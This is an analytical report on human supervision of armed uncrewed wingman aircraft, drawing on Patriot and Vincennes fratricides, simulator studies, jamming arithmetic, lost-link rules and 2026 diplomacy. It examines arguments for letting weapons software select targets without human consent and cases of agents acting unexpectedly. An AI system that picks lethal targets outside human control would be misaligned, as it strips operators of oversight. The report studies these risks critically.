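Participants identified targets significantly less accurately when they received bad advice, even though they could check it on the same tablet. They followed fewer recommendations in missions with bad advice and rated their trust at about 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 in missions with good advice. But when the quality of the advice changed partway through a mission, their trust didn't change significantly. That is dangerous if the software works well against the first few targets and then has to handle something unfamiliar.

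Pilots in combat might take even longer to lose trust in bad advice. Participants in the simulator got a message after each decision saying whether they had been right, but a pilot supervising CCAs may not learn for hours, if ever, what a missile hit.

The Air Force has run similar tests. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which experienced fighter pilots watched four CCAs for errors, reported odd behavior and chose one to strike a ground target. An unreliable aircraft in the group didn't significantly reduce the pilots' trust. That is sensible if the fault is confined to one aircraft, but CCAs that run the same mission software could all make the same mistake. In a later test with the same simulator, seven fighter pilots each flew a jet while supervising four CCAs for 60 to 90 minutes at a time. Early results showed no significant difference in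 reported workload between flights with four identical CCAs and flights with CCAs that carried different weapons and amounts of fuel.

In a live exercise in Florida, an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jets, according to Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. Naval Aviation News' *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026) describes Navy practice in which F-35 pilots worked with simulated CCAs. The pilots directed them from touch-screen tablets, NextGenDefense reported.

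This is fairly good evidence that a pilot can direct two to four uncrewed aircraft while flying another, but much weaker evidence that the pilot can judge several shots at once. Scielzo and Lin tried to raise the workload by adding hostile boats that participants had to avoid, but suspected that this wasn't demanding enough to affect performance.

### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than the evidence justifies. A person may act on bad advice, or may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces can contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. A pilot supervising several CCAs has an extra reason to trust the software, since checking everything would mean falling behind.

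The best-known military case is the Patriot, the Army's ground-based air defense system. An operator must authorize each attack in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. His 1992 paper warned of the risks of automatic mode, but the Army had come to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

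In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent a coded query but received no answer, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

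The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so it was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have shown that the track was friendly.

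US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense," according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then tried to give people more control. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look. In early April, Patriot radars reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce these "ghost tracks". An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched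 for a target with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The standby order was meant to ensure that a human decided whether to fire. Under that order, the officer's instruction to get ready had the effect of an instruction to fire, because the officer either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. A CCA pilot could make the same kind of mistake by switching an aircraft from "hold" to "ready" without remembering that it already had a target.

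Having more people involved didn't help much either. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. If they all relied on the same kind of false data, they weren't checking the target independently.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong 82 percent of the time. Software that is 99.9 percent accurate with friendly aircraft can therefore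 produce mostly false alarms when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon bought the software. Operators had little say until the design was almost finished, and exercises had already exposed the problems with identifying friendly aircraft. Hawley also criticizes that process, but gives more weight to short training and rote drills. Both explanations can be true, since poor design made the job difficult and operators weren't trained well enough to do it. The Air Force can still avoid poor design in the CCA, because it hasn't yet chosen the supplier of the mission software or settled what pilots will see.

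*Machine Failing* also covers a case in which the computer's data were correct. In 1988, the Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. One possible explanation is that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and the old number then belonged to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the jet instead of the airliner. A team of CCAs will constantly exchange tracks, so a pilot needs a clear warning whenever a target's track number changes.

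The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one urgent track, about a minute to consider it and the power to hold fire. None of the Patriot cases involved one person supervising too many machines, so keeping a CCA pilot below the fan-out limit is not enough to ensure good judgment. The pilot also needs independent evidence and some experience of the software being wrong.

Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 2003 the Army taught Patriot operators to question the system's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of new Patriot software still produced similar incidents, especially when events did not follow the script. CCA pilots will be less bored because they will be busy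 flying, but they will also have less time to notice that something has changed.

### A manual for commanding software agents

Search proposes that the Air Force write a manual for anyone who commands an "agent", meaning software that works out for itself how to carry out an order. The manual would apply to every aircraft that uses such software, whoever built the airframe. The service already has manuals of this kind for missions such as flight testing and medical evacuation. Search thinks that changing each aircraft's manual would be too slow and that the Pentagon's directive is the wrong place for such detailed guidance.

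The proposal grew out of the flight tests. Search writes that a single keystroke changed the job from pilot to "something like a dog handler". On its first live flight, the software made an inappropriate turn during a task that would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. Search stepped in with the preplanned heading to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a possible midair collision. An expert was on call throughout the test, but a combat pilot would have no such help and might have three other CCAs to watch.

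Pilots have traditionally treated unexpected behavior as a malfunction, which Search argues is the wrong habit when working with an agent. If part of a patrol area closed, for example, an agent might cut across a corner to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary. The manual would help pilots judge whether such behavior was a clever solution or a malfunction.

The risk rating would depend on how hard a task is for the software, which may not match how hard it is for a person. An agent trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a bombing mission than to supporting troops in an area of a different shape. Simulations would show how reliably the agent performed each task, and operators would compare its training conditions with the conditions on the day of the mission.

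The pilot's spare attention would also count toward the rating. Search describes a pilot who, while racing to intercept an enemy fighter, can send only one command every five minutes. If that pilot divided those commands equally among four CCAs, each aircraft would get one every 20 minutes. The same order would therefore be riskier for a busy fighter pilot to give than for an operator on the ground. Taking attention into account is more useful than setting a fixed number of aircraft per pilot, because it allows the safe number to change during a mission.

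But the proposal also makes supervision harder, because the pilot can no longer treat every surprise as a fault and intervene at once. Some surprises may be good ideas, so the pilot has to work out which kind each one is, and that increases interaction time. The extra delay matters little on a patrol, but it could be fatal if the aircraft is lining up a shot. For anything that affects which target the CCA will attack, it would be safer to keep treating every surprise as a fault, so that an unexpected change stops the attack until the pilot has looked at it.

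Search expects people to keep control of target selection and weapon employment, but it also lists the timing of weapons release among the tasks a manual could rate. A pilot who had chosen the target might let the agent choose when to fire. The manual would then need to specify how long the agent could wait and what should make it ask the pilot again.

### Giving the pilot more time to judge

The Air Force could ease the pilot's workload by letting a pilot approve several targets together, reducing the number of approval requests, or adding people. Some of these measures keep a human judgment at the time of the shot, while others move it earlier, when the person deciding knows less.

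Marking a group of targets moves the judgment earlier, though usually not by much. Checking four jets separately at ten seconds each takes 40 seconds, too long for a 30-second window. If they are flying in formation and came from the same enemy base, the pilot might check them as a group in 20 seconds, because much of the evidence applies to all four. But the pilot looks less closely at each one and could miss a friendly jet that had joined the formation to chase the others. The last missile might also leave several minutes after the pilot's decision, so the CCA should report any change in the group before firing.

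Software can send the pilot fewer requests without reducing the pilot's judgment over weapons release. If two CCAs detect the same enemy fighter, the software can merge their requests into one. It can also hold back requests for targets that are out of range. Neither step causes a shot that a human hasn't considered. But if the software stops sending requests for targets it classifies as obvious and attacks them itself, whoever set the threshold for "obvious" has made the decision, probably before takeoff, and the CCA is an autonomous weapon under the directive.

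The Air Force could also limit how many CCAs may request a shot at once. A pilot might lead eight aircraft but allow only three to have open requests, while the others searched, jammed or acted as decoys. At ten seconds per decision, the pilot could answer all three requests within the 30-second window in the example. However, some CCAs would miss good shots, which a commander facing a large attack might not accept.

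Adding a second crew member would provide more attention, which is scarce, and still let a human judge each request at the time of the shot. The F-15E has a back seat, but the F-22 and F-35 do not, so their extra person would have to be in another aircraft or on the ground. In 30 seconds, two people could in theory judge six requests, instead of the three one person could judge. If they spent the first five seconds agreeing on who would take which request, they could finish only four, two each. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci built a simulation to study whether a team of operators achieves as much as its members would separately.

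Lockheed Martin has tried assigning supervision to a dedicated person. Defense and Munitions' *Skunk Works demonstrates airborne battle management of AI-controlled aircraft* describes air-to-air flight tests in which a human battle manager oversaw AI-controlled aircraft. Someone in that role has more time than a fighter pilot to examine each target. The F/A-18 shootdown suggests that this second person should also have a different source of evidence, such as another radar, because two people looking at the same false track are likely to make the same mistake.

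Operators in different places could also share control of one CCA. A fighter pilot might direct its movements while a controller on a radar plane approved its shots. This also keeps human judgment at the time of the shot, and could improve it, since the controller would have the wider air picture that the Patriot crew lacked when it shot down the Tornado. But it requires another data link and a clear rule about who has the final say. The pilot and controller might each assume that the other had identified the target. The display should name who has firing authority, and the CCA should accept approval only from that person.

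Practice can help pilots decide faster while leaving the decisions to them. In one virtual-reality experiment, 40 military aircrew flew a simulated mission on two consecutive days, and some also did 45 minutes of repeated target-checking exercises. The trained group made significantly fewer errors and responded faster, but both groups reported a similar drop in workload on the second day. A pilot who finds the job easier is not necessarily judging targets better, so the Air Force should measure errors as well as ask pilots how many CCAs they can handle.

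## The argument that jamming and enemy autonomy will force humans out

Every way of authorizing a CCA to fire needs a working radio link at some point. Some officials and analysts expect a capable enemy to cut that link, and they doubt that humans could then keep approving each shot.

Proponents of this argument expect that in a major war, probably with China, the enemy will jam the links between crewed fighters and CCAs. They argue that a CCA that needs human consent for every shot can't fight without a link, and that even when the link works, an enemy aircraft that needs no consent will fire first. They conclude that the side that insists on consent will keep losing until it gives up the rule.

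Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force until January 2025, told a defense conference in December 2023 that "if the human is in the loop, you will lose," according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* (2023). He added that people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had just briefed him on fighter combat between humans and AI. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that the AI "wins routinely" because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI needs a microsecond.

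In July 2024 Kendall said in Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) that adversaries "won't be bothered by this at all" and would relax their constraints further as the fighting got harder. He evidently saw human consent as a handicap in combat, but in the same interview he said the Air Force would keep its policy of "meaningful human control", which he thought left "a lot of gray space" about how certain one must be that a target is a threat.

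Horowitz wrote in 2025 that autonomous weapons were "increasingly critical" as the United States prepared to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Some defense leaders think the country may have to develop such weapons if "competitors choose to do so", according to a March 2026 Congressional Research Service paper. Experts quoted in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) thought that faster computing and communication between machines would "inevitably" reduce people to supervisors, especially of drone swarms. The Air Force's public position has since moved toward human control, with a July 2026 promise that an operator will decide on every weapons release.

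### Whether the link will fail

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a receiver is tuned to. Its success depends on how strong the noise is compared with the signal, and radio signals weaken with the square of distance. A fighter close to its CCA therefore starts with a large advantage over a distant jammer.

Suppose the fighter is 20 kilometers behind the CCA and the jammer is 200 kilometers ahead of it. If both transmit with equal power, the fighter's signal is 100 times stronger than the jammer's noise when it reaches the CCA. If the CCA also has a directional antenna that points back at the fighter and is 1,000 times less sensitive to signals from the front, the jammer needs 100,000 times the fighter's power to match the fighter's signal. The F-22 and F-35 already have directional links for communicating with aircraft of their own type. The Air Force wanted these links mainly because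 narrow beams are hard for an enemy to detect.

Messages from the CCA to the fighter are easier to jam. To receive them, the fighter has to point its antenna forward, which may also be toward the jammer. The antenna then gives little protection, and a jammer 220 kilometers from the fighter needs only about 120 times the CCA's power. The pilot might therefore be able to send an order but not receive the evidence needed to decide whether to give it.

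Slowing the transmission helps short messages get through jamming, because each bit carries more energy. At a hundredth of the normal speed, an order that took eight milliseconds takes 0.8 seconds, which hardly matters, but a picture of the target that took eight seconds takes more than 13 minutes. Partial jamming is therefore likely to impair the pilot's judgment before it stops the pilot from consenting. A rule that requires only a "yes" could still be followed, but the pilot would have less information about the target when giving it.

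Distance is the main weakness of this defense. If the CCA flies 100 kilometers ahead of the fighter and the jammer is 120 kilometers beyond the CCA, the fighter's signal gains almost no advantage from being closer. The Air Force has not published how far apart the aircraft will fly. A pilot who stays close keeps a better link but gives up some of the safety that the CCA was supposed to provide. Another CCA halfway between them could relay messages, but it would then be less available for other tasks. Jamming for a few seconds at the right moment could be enough to stop a shot, although a powerful transmitter reveals its own location and exposes itself to attack.

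The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that jamming can defeat uncrewed aircraft on a large scale. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. Most were small, cheap drones with simple radios that flew low, near enemy jammers and often far from their operators. A CCA with a directional link to a nearby fighter is much harder to jam, so Ukraine's loss rate doesn't apply to CCAs.

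Engineers responded to the jamming partly with software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. The operator picks a target on a video screen, and the drone keeps steering toward it after the picture breaks up. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Both armies also turned to drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio noise can't affect.

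In both cases the drone overcomes the jamming while a person still chooses the target, so it remains semi-autonomous. Weapons that pick their own targets have been slower to spread. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. Horowitz is right that the war showed why remotely piloted aircraft need more autonomy, but so far it has mostly shown a need for autonomy in navigation and guidance.

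Removing the human doesn't protect an aircraft from electronic warfare, either. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, describe a Chinese approach of hiding real signals and injecting false ones. They worry about how to train a machine to treat its own inputs as possibly false, and they point out that an enemy who discovers standard countermeasures can use them for deception. Even a CCA that tested its data for signs of deception could be vulnerable, because the enemy could learn to fool the test. If jamming an autonomous CCA's link has no effect, the enemy will try to fool its sensors, and no pilot will be there to notice that the sensor data makes no sense.

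### What a CCA may do on lost link

A CCA that loses contact with its pilot could go home, finish an attack the pilot had already authorized, defend itself, or select new targets. The Air Force has not said which of these its aircraft will do.

Larger military drones normally fly home when they lose their link. They wait for a set time in case the link returns, then follow a route loaded before takeoff. The wait matters because links also drop for harmless reasons, such as a wing blocking an antenna in a turn, and because a formation may keep radio silence on purpose. The flight home has its own dangers. Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011 and claimed to have cut its link and fed it false navigation signals, though US officials blamed a malfunction. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 combat drones over Ukraine, apparently after its controllers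 had lost it. Still, flying home raises no difficulty about weapons release as long as the CCA doesn't fire on the way.

**Finishing an authorized attack** keeps the CCA semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected the target before the link failed. The CCA can use its own radar to send corrections to the missile without the fighter's help. But the pilot can no longer cancel the attack, even if the target turns out to be friendly ten seconds later. A human has still decided to release the weapon, as the Air Force promised, but the operator no longer has command "at all times".

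If a CCA cancelled every attack when its link dropped, an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming it briefly at the right moment. Letting the pilot's permission expire after a short time is a reasonable compromise. With a 30-second limit, a CCA that lost its link would finish the attack only if the permission was still valid and it had tracked the target without a break. The pilot would go at most 30 seconds without being able to veto the attack.

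A CCA can defend itself without releasing a weapon by turning away, dropping decoys or jamming an incoming missile's radar. But firing an interceptor would break the Air Force's promise, though the directive exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review. It is doubtful that a CCA out of contact still counts as supervised. The Department of Defense defines a supervised system as one whose operators can step in even after a "failure", and its definition of failure lists degraded communications and jamming. Read literally, the definition excludes a defensive mode that no one can stop once the link is jammed. A program office could answer that the system only has to be *designed* to allow intervention, and that a design with several backup links meets this test.

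**Selecting new targets** makes the CCA an autonomous weapon system. It would need senior review unless an exemption applied, and it would plainly break the promise. Only this last behavior would meet the need described in the jamming argument, because it lets the aircraft keep attacking new enemies after it loses contact with its human operator.

A 2012 Pentagon directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous systems on uncrewed aircraft from picking their own targets after losing communications. The Pentagon kept this rule in a later amended version but dropped it from the 2023 text. The change is smaller than it looks, because the rule never applied to autonomous weapons, which senior officials could approve under either version. But the rule did give testers a specific requirement to check on a semi-autonomous CCA, by cutting the link and seeing whether the aircraft picked a target.

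The 2023 text has a more general rule about attacks that go beyond the operator's intentions. In 2012 the Department of Defense required a weapon to finish an engagement within the intended time, or else end it or "seek" more input from a human operator before continuing. The 2023 version adds the intended area and other relevant limits, and replaces "seek" with "obtain". A CCA with a jammed link could seek input by transmitting a request that nobody hears, but the new wording requires it to get an answer before continuing. If its target flies out of the intended area while the link is down, the aircraft has to break off.

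This rule handles lost links well, but its effect depends on the limits people set beforehand. A CCA soon has to stop if a pilot's permission covers one aircraft for 30 seconds, but it could keep acting for two hours without needing to ask if a commander's permission covers a large area for that long. Scharre also notes that the new text softens the standard of proof. Testing and training used to have to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, and now they have to provide "sufficient confidence".

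In the glossary, the Pentagon also says that it wants to reduce the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming, but that this doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". An officer who wanted CCAs to keep fighting after losing their communications link could cite that sentence. It supports accepting some risk in attacks that the rules otherwise allow, but it doesn't permit a semi-autonomous weapon to choose its own targets.

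### What a few seconds cost

Kendall is right that a human takes tenths of a second to react and a machine takes a microsecond. How much that difference matters depends on how long the fight lasts, and long-range missile fights last more than a minute.

Suppose a CCA and an enemy drone are flying toward each other, each at 300 meters a second, and both can fire when they are 100 kilometers apart. Their missiles average 1,000 meters a second. The enemy drone fires at once, and its missile arrives after 77 seconds. The CCA waits five seconds for its pilot's consent. By then the gap has closed to 97 kilometers, so its missile takes about 75 seconds and arrives 2.7 seconds after the enemy's. The CCA's missile no longer needs the CCA once its own radar has locked on, so it may well hit even though the CCA has just been destroyed.

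In this example, a five-second delay matters far less than being detected first. If the enemy detects the CCA 30 kilometers before the CCA detects the enemy, the enemy gains 50 seconds at the same closing speed. Stealth, better sensors and longer-range missiles therefore help more than a quicker decision to fire. A pilot who can see the target coming will also usually have time to authorize it before it comes into range, which eliminates the delay.

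Seconds do matter in some situations. A missile fired from five kilometers away arrives within seconds, and a pilot who takes five seconds to decide has probably lost. An enemy that attacks in numbers can also force more decisions than one pilot can make in time, however fast their reflexes. Small delays also add up if several exchanges of missiles follow one another. Kendall's warning applies much better to these situations than to a single shot at 100 kilometers.

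The research behind the warning was mostly about close combat. In a 2020 DARPA simulator contest, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The software was given its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can guarantee. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program then moved to real flights in the X-62A, an F-16 the Air Force had modified to fly under experimental software.

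Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A on 21 test flights, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base, and the two jets came within about 600 meters of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over from the AI during the dogfights. DARPA and the Air Force announced the flights in April 2024 but declined to say who had won.

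These trials are good evidence that software can fly a fighter hard, close to another aircraft, while keeping to safety rules, but weak evidence that requiring human consent to fire loses battles. Nobody fired a missile, and the accounts mention no jamming. There was only one other jet and everyone knew whose it was, so nobody had to work out whether it was an enemy. The fights also took place within sight of the opponent, whereas the missile CCAs have fired so far is meant for targets much farther away. Kendall's statement that the AI "wins routinely" therefore applies only to maneuvering and aiming.

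A pilot can hand over those tasks without handing over the choice of target. The pilot might mark an enemy jet once, and the software could then fly the dogfight and fire when it had the best chance of a hit. That is semi-autonomous under the directive, and it would add no delay during the turns. Kendall went further after riding in the X-62A in May 2024, telling the Associated Press that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He couldn't have learned from the ride how well the AI would distinguish a bomber from an airliner.

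### What is known about Chinese uncrewed fighters

China is building aircraft that could meet CCAs in combat. It showed the FH-97A, a jet-powered wingman drone, at the Zhuhai air show in 2022. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed several larger uncrewed jets, including some that state media described as designed for air superiority. Later that year, state media showed the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with a J-20 fighter. China also has a two-seat version of the J-20, and many foreign analysts think the second crew member will direct drones.

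How China will control these aircraft is mostly guesswork. Observers at a parade can see an airframe, or perhaps a model of one, but not who authorizes a shot. If the second seat in the J-20 is for a drone controller, China intends at least some of its drones to work under a person close by. Its armed forces also have a tradition of centralized command, which might make their leaders reluctant to let software pick targets. But China has declined some limits proposed by the United States. Bajak reported in 2023 that neither China nor Russia had signed an American-led pledge on the responsible use of military AI.

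China's diplomatic position would allow it to use an uncrewed fighter that chose its own targets, as long as the fighter accepted a recall order. In 2018 China told the UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined such weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, they had to be impossible to stop once started.

Kendall may be right that China will relax its constraints under stress, but this is a prediction about what leaders would do in a war. It also applies to the United States, which already uses automatic modes when missiles arrive too fast for its crews. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If each side removes the human because it expects the other to, both end up with autonomous weapons, even if both would have preferred to keep human consent. Neither can easily check on the other, since radar can't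 show whether a person approved the launch of a missile it detects.

### Consent before the link fails, or missed shots

Defenders of human consent mainly reply that the pilot can authorize attacks before the link fails, or that the Air Force can accept that some CCAs will miss chances to fire.

Advance authorization can take very different forms. If the pilot marks particular aircraft while the link still works, the CCA stays semi-autonomous and a person has considered each target. This works well for enemies that both aircraft can see at long range, but badly for ones that appear after the jamming starts. Authorizing a type of target in an area, as with Horowitz's bomber-hunting CCA, also covers enemies that appear later, but the aircraft then selects its own targets. Anyone who accepts Horowitz's view that the commander's judgment is enough can agree with every step of the argument about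 jamming and still deny that humans are being forced out, because a human authorized the mission. Someone who thinks a person should examine each target will conclude that humans are being forced out.

The cost of accepting missed shots depends on how often the link fails when a CCA has a chance to fire. Suppose, again for illustration, that a force of CCAs gets 100 chances to fire and its links are down for 20 of them. If pilots had already marked the target in half of those cases, requiring consent would lose the other ten shots. A fleet of 500 would need about 55 more aircraft to make up for that ten percent loss. At the target price of less than $28 million each, they would cost roughly $1.5 billion.

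That calculation is probably too optimistic. Jamming doesn't affect all periods equally, and an enemy would save its strongest jamming for its main attack. Every link might then fail at once, and extra aircraft with the same links wouldn't help. If the missed shots let bombers reach an air base or a carrier, the loss could be far greater than a few drones.

Letting the aircraft choose its own targets also risks attacks on the wrong aircraft. If the software chooses wrongly once in every 20 attacks, then 20 shots that would otherwise have been lost will include about one at the wrong aircraft. A commander might accept that risk over an empty ocean in the path of an enemy bomber force, but most would not near a civil air route or with friendly fighters returning from a raid. The error rate is likely to be higher under jamming than in tests, because an enemy that jams the link will also be trying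 to deceive the sensors.

The case for dropping human consent is therefore strongest for a CCA sent deep into enemy airspace, far from any crewed aircraft, against targets that are easy to recognize. It is much weaker for the job the Air Force describes, in which the CCA flies with a fighter and takes orders from the fighter's pilot. To keep its promise, the Air Force could plan missions so that CCAs carrying missiles stay within reach of a human, and send unarmed ones farther ahead to search, jam and act as decoys. That would mean a real loss of range, but the Air Force can choose to accept it, so dropping consent is not inevitable.

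### The diplomacy of November 2026

If the argument depends on fear of the enemy's choices, a US-China agreement could weaken it. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI.

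Bessent described the agreement in two ways that would affect CCAs very differently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this covers every missile a CCA fires. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Since firing one missile at one fighter is hardly a major operation, this wording would let a general order an air campaign and leave thousands of individual shots to software.

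China's public language is broader and vaguer. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The phrase "always under human control" had already appeared in Stan's coverage of their September meeting, *'Always under human control'* (2026). It could mean that a person approves each attack, or only that a person can switch the system off. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen gathering, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

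Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The reported details come from Bessent's remarks to CNBC. The agreement shows that both leaders were willing to let the public hear that humans would stay involved, which casts some doubt on the idea that China rejects all such limits. But it gives American planners no reason to assume that Chinese drones will need human permission to fire.

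On November 21, two days after the leaders met, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified, agreed at a UN conference in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to making it binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but they did not succeed. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, ABC News reported, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

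Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could take a more pessimistic view. A text in 2028 would at least arrive before the end of the decade, when the Air Force hopes to have an operational CCA force. But the convention works by consensus, so any member, including the countries now building uncrewed fighters, can block a rule on who must approve a shot.

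## Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat

Australia's uncrewed wingman, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, shot down a jet-powered target drone in December 2025. Seven months later, a US CCA fired a missile for the first time, at a simulated target. Boeing and the Australian Department of Defence have said more about who gave the orders in the Australian test than the U.S. Air Force has about its own tests. A human operator approved the Australian shot, but Australia's published policy doesn't require human approval.

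### The aircraft in late 2026

Boeing's Australian subsidiary builds the MQ-28, which the Australian Department of Defence (2025) calls the first military aircraft designed in the country in more than 50 years. It is 11.7 meters long and has a range of 3,700 kilometers, according to Szondy's *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* (2026). Crews can swap the nose to change its sensors. Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, said in *Press Conference, Sydney* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) that the aircraft would also be able to carry missiles, so an enemy who saw one couldn't be sure whether it was there to gather information or to attack.

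Australia has ordered 18 Ghost Bats: eight Block 1 test aircraft, nine of the improved Block 2, and one Block 3 with internal weapons bays. In February 2026, *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reported that the air force was on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028, the same as the number of Block 2 and Block 3 aircraft on order. Conroy wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, each costing a tenth as much as the crewed aircraft. The American goal is a third.

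The MQ-28 has since dropped its first bomb, at a US Navy range in California. *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the aircraft flew itself to a release position while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. Once it was in position, a Boeing operator at a ground station authorized the attack, and the aircraft released an inert Small Diameter Bomb. Boeing announced the test in December 2026 but hasn't disclosed the date of the test or the target.

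### The missile shot at Woomera

The missile test took place on December 8, 2025, over the Woomera range in South Australia. The MQ-28 carried one AIM-120 on a pylon under its fuselage. Early coverage, such as TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, could not establish which aircraft had found the target, but Boeing (2025) described most of the sequence in its announcement.

Three aircraft took off from separate locations: the MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail radar plane. Once they were airborne, an operator on the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, meaning responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the engagement. The Super Hornet, flying in formation with the MQ-28, identified and tracked the target, an Australian-made Phoenix drone standing in for an enemy fighter. All three aircraft shared the targeting data. The MQ-28 then adjusted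 its position, received authorization from the E-7A to engage, and destroyed the Phoenix with a missile.

According to Breaking Defense's *Aussies buy seven more MQ-28 Ghost Bat CCAs following live-fire demo* (2025), Colin Miller, who runs Boeing's Phantom Works division, said the operator gave only four major commands: takeoff, combat air patrol, commitment to intercept the target, and clearance to arm and fire. Someone other than the E-7A operator presumably gave the takeoff command, since the E-7A took over only after takeoff.

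Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, chief of the Royal Australian Air Force, also placed the decision aboard the E-7A radar plane. He told reporters that the target was handed off to the E-7A and that its custodian gave the MQ-28 the "command authorities" to engage and fire.

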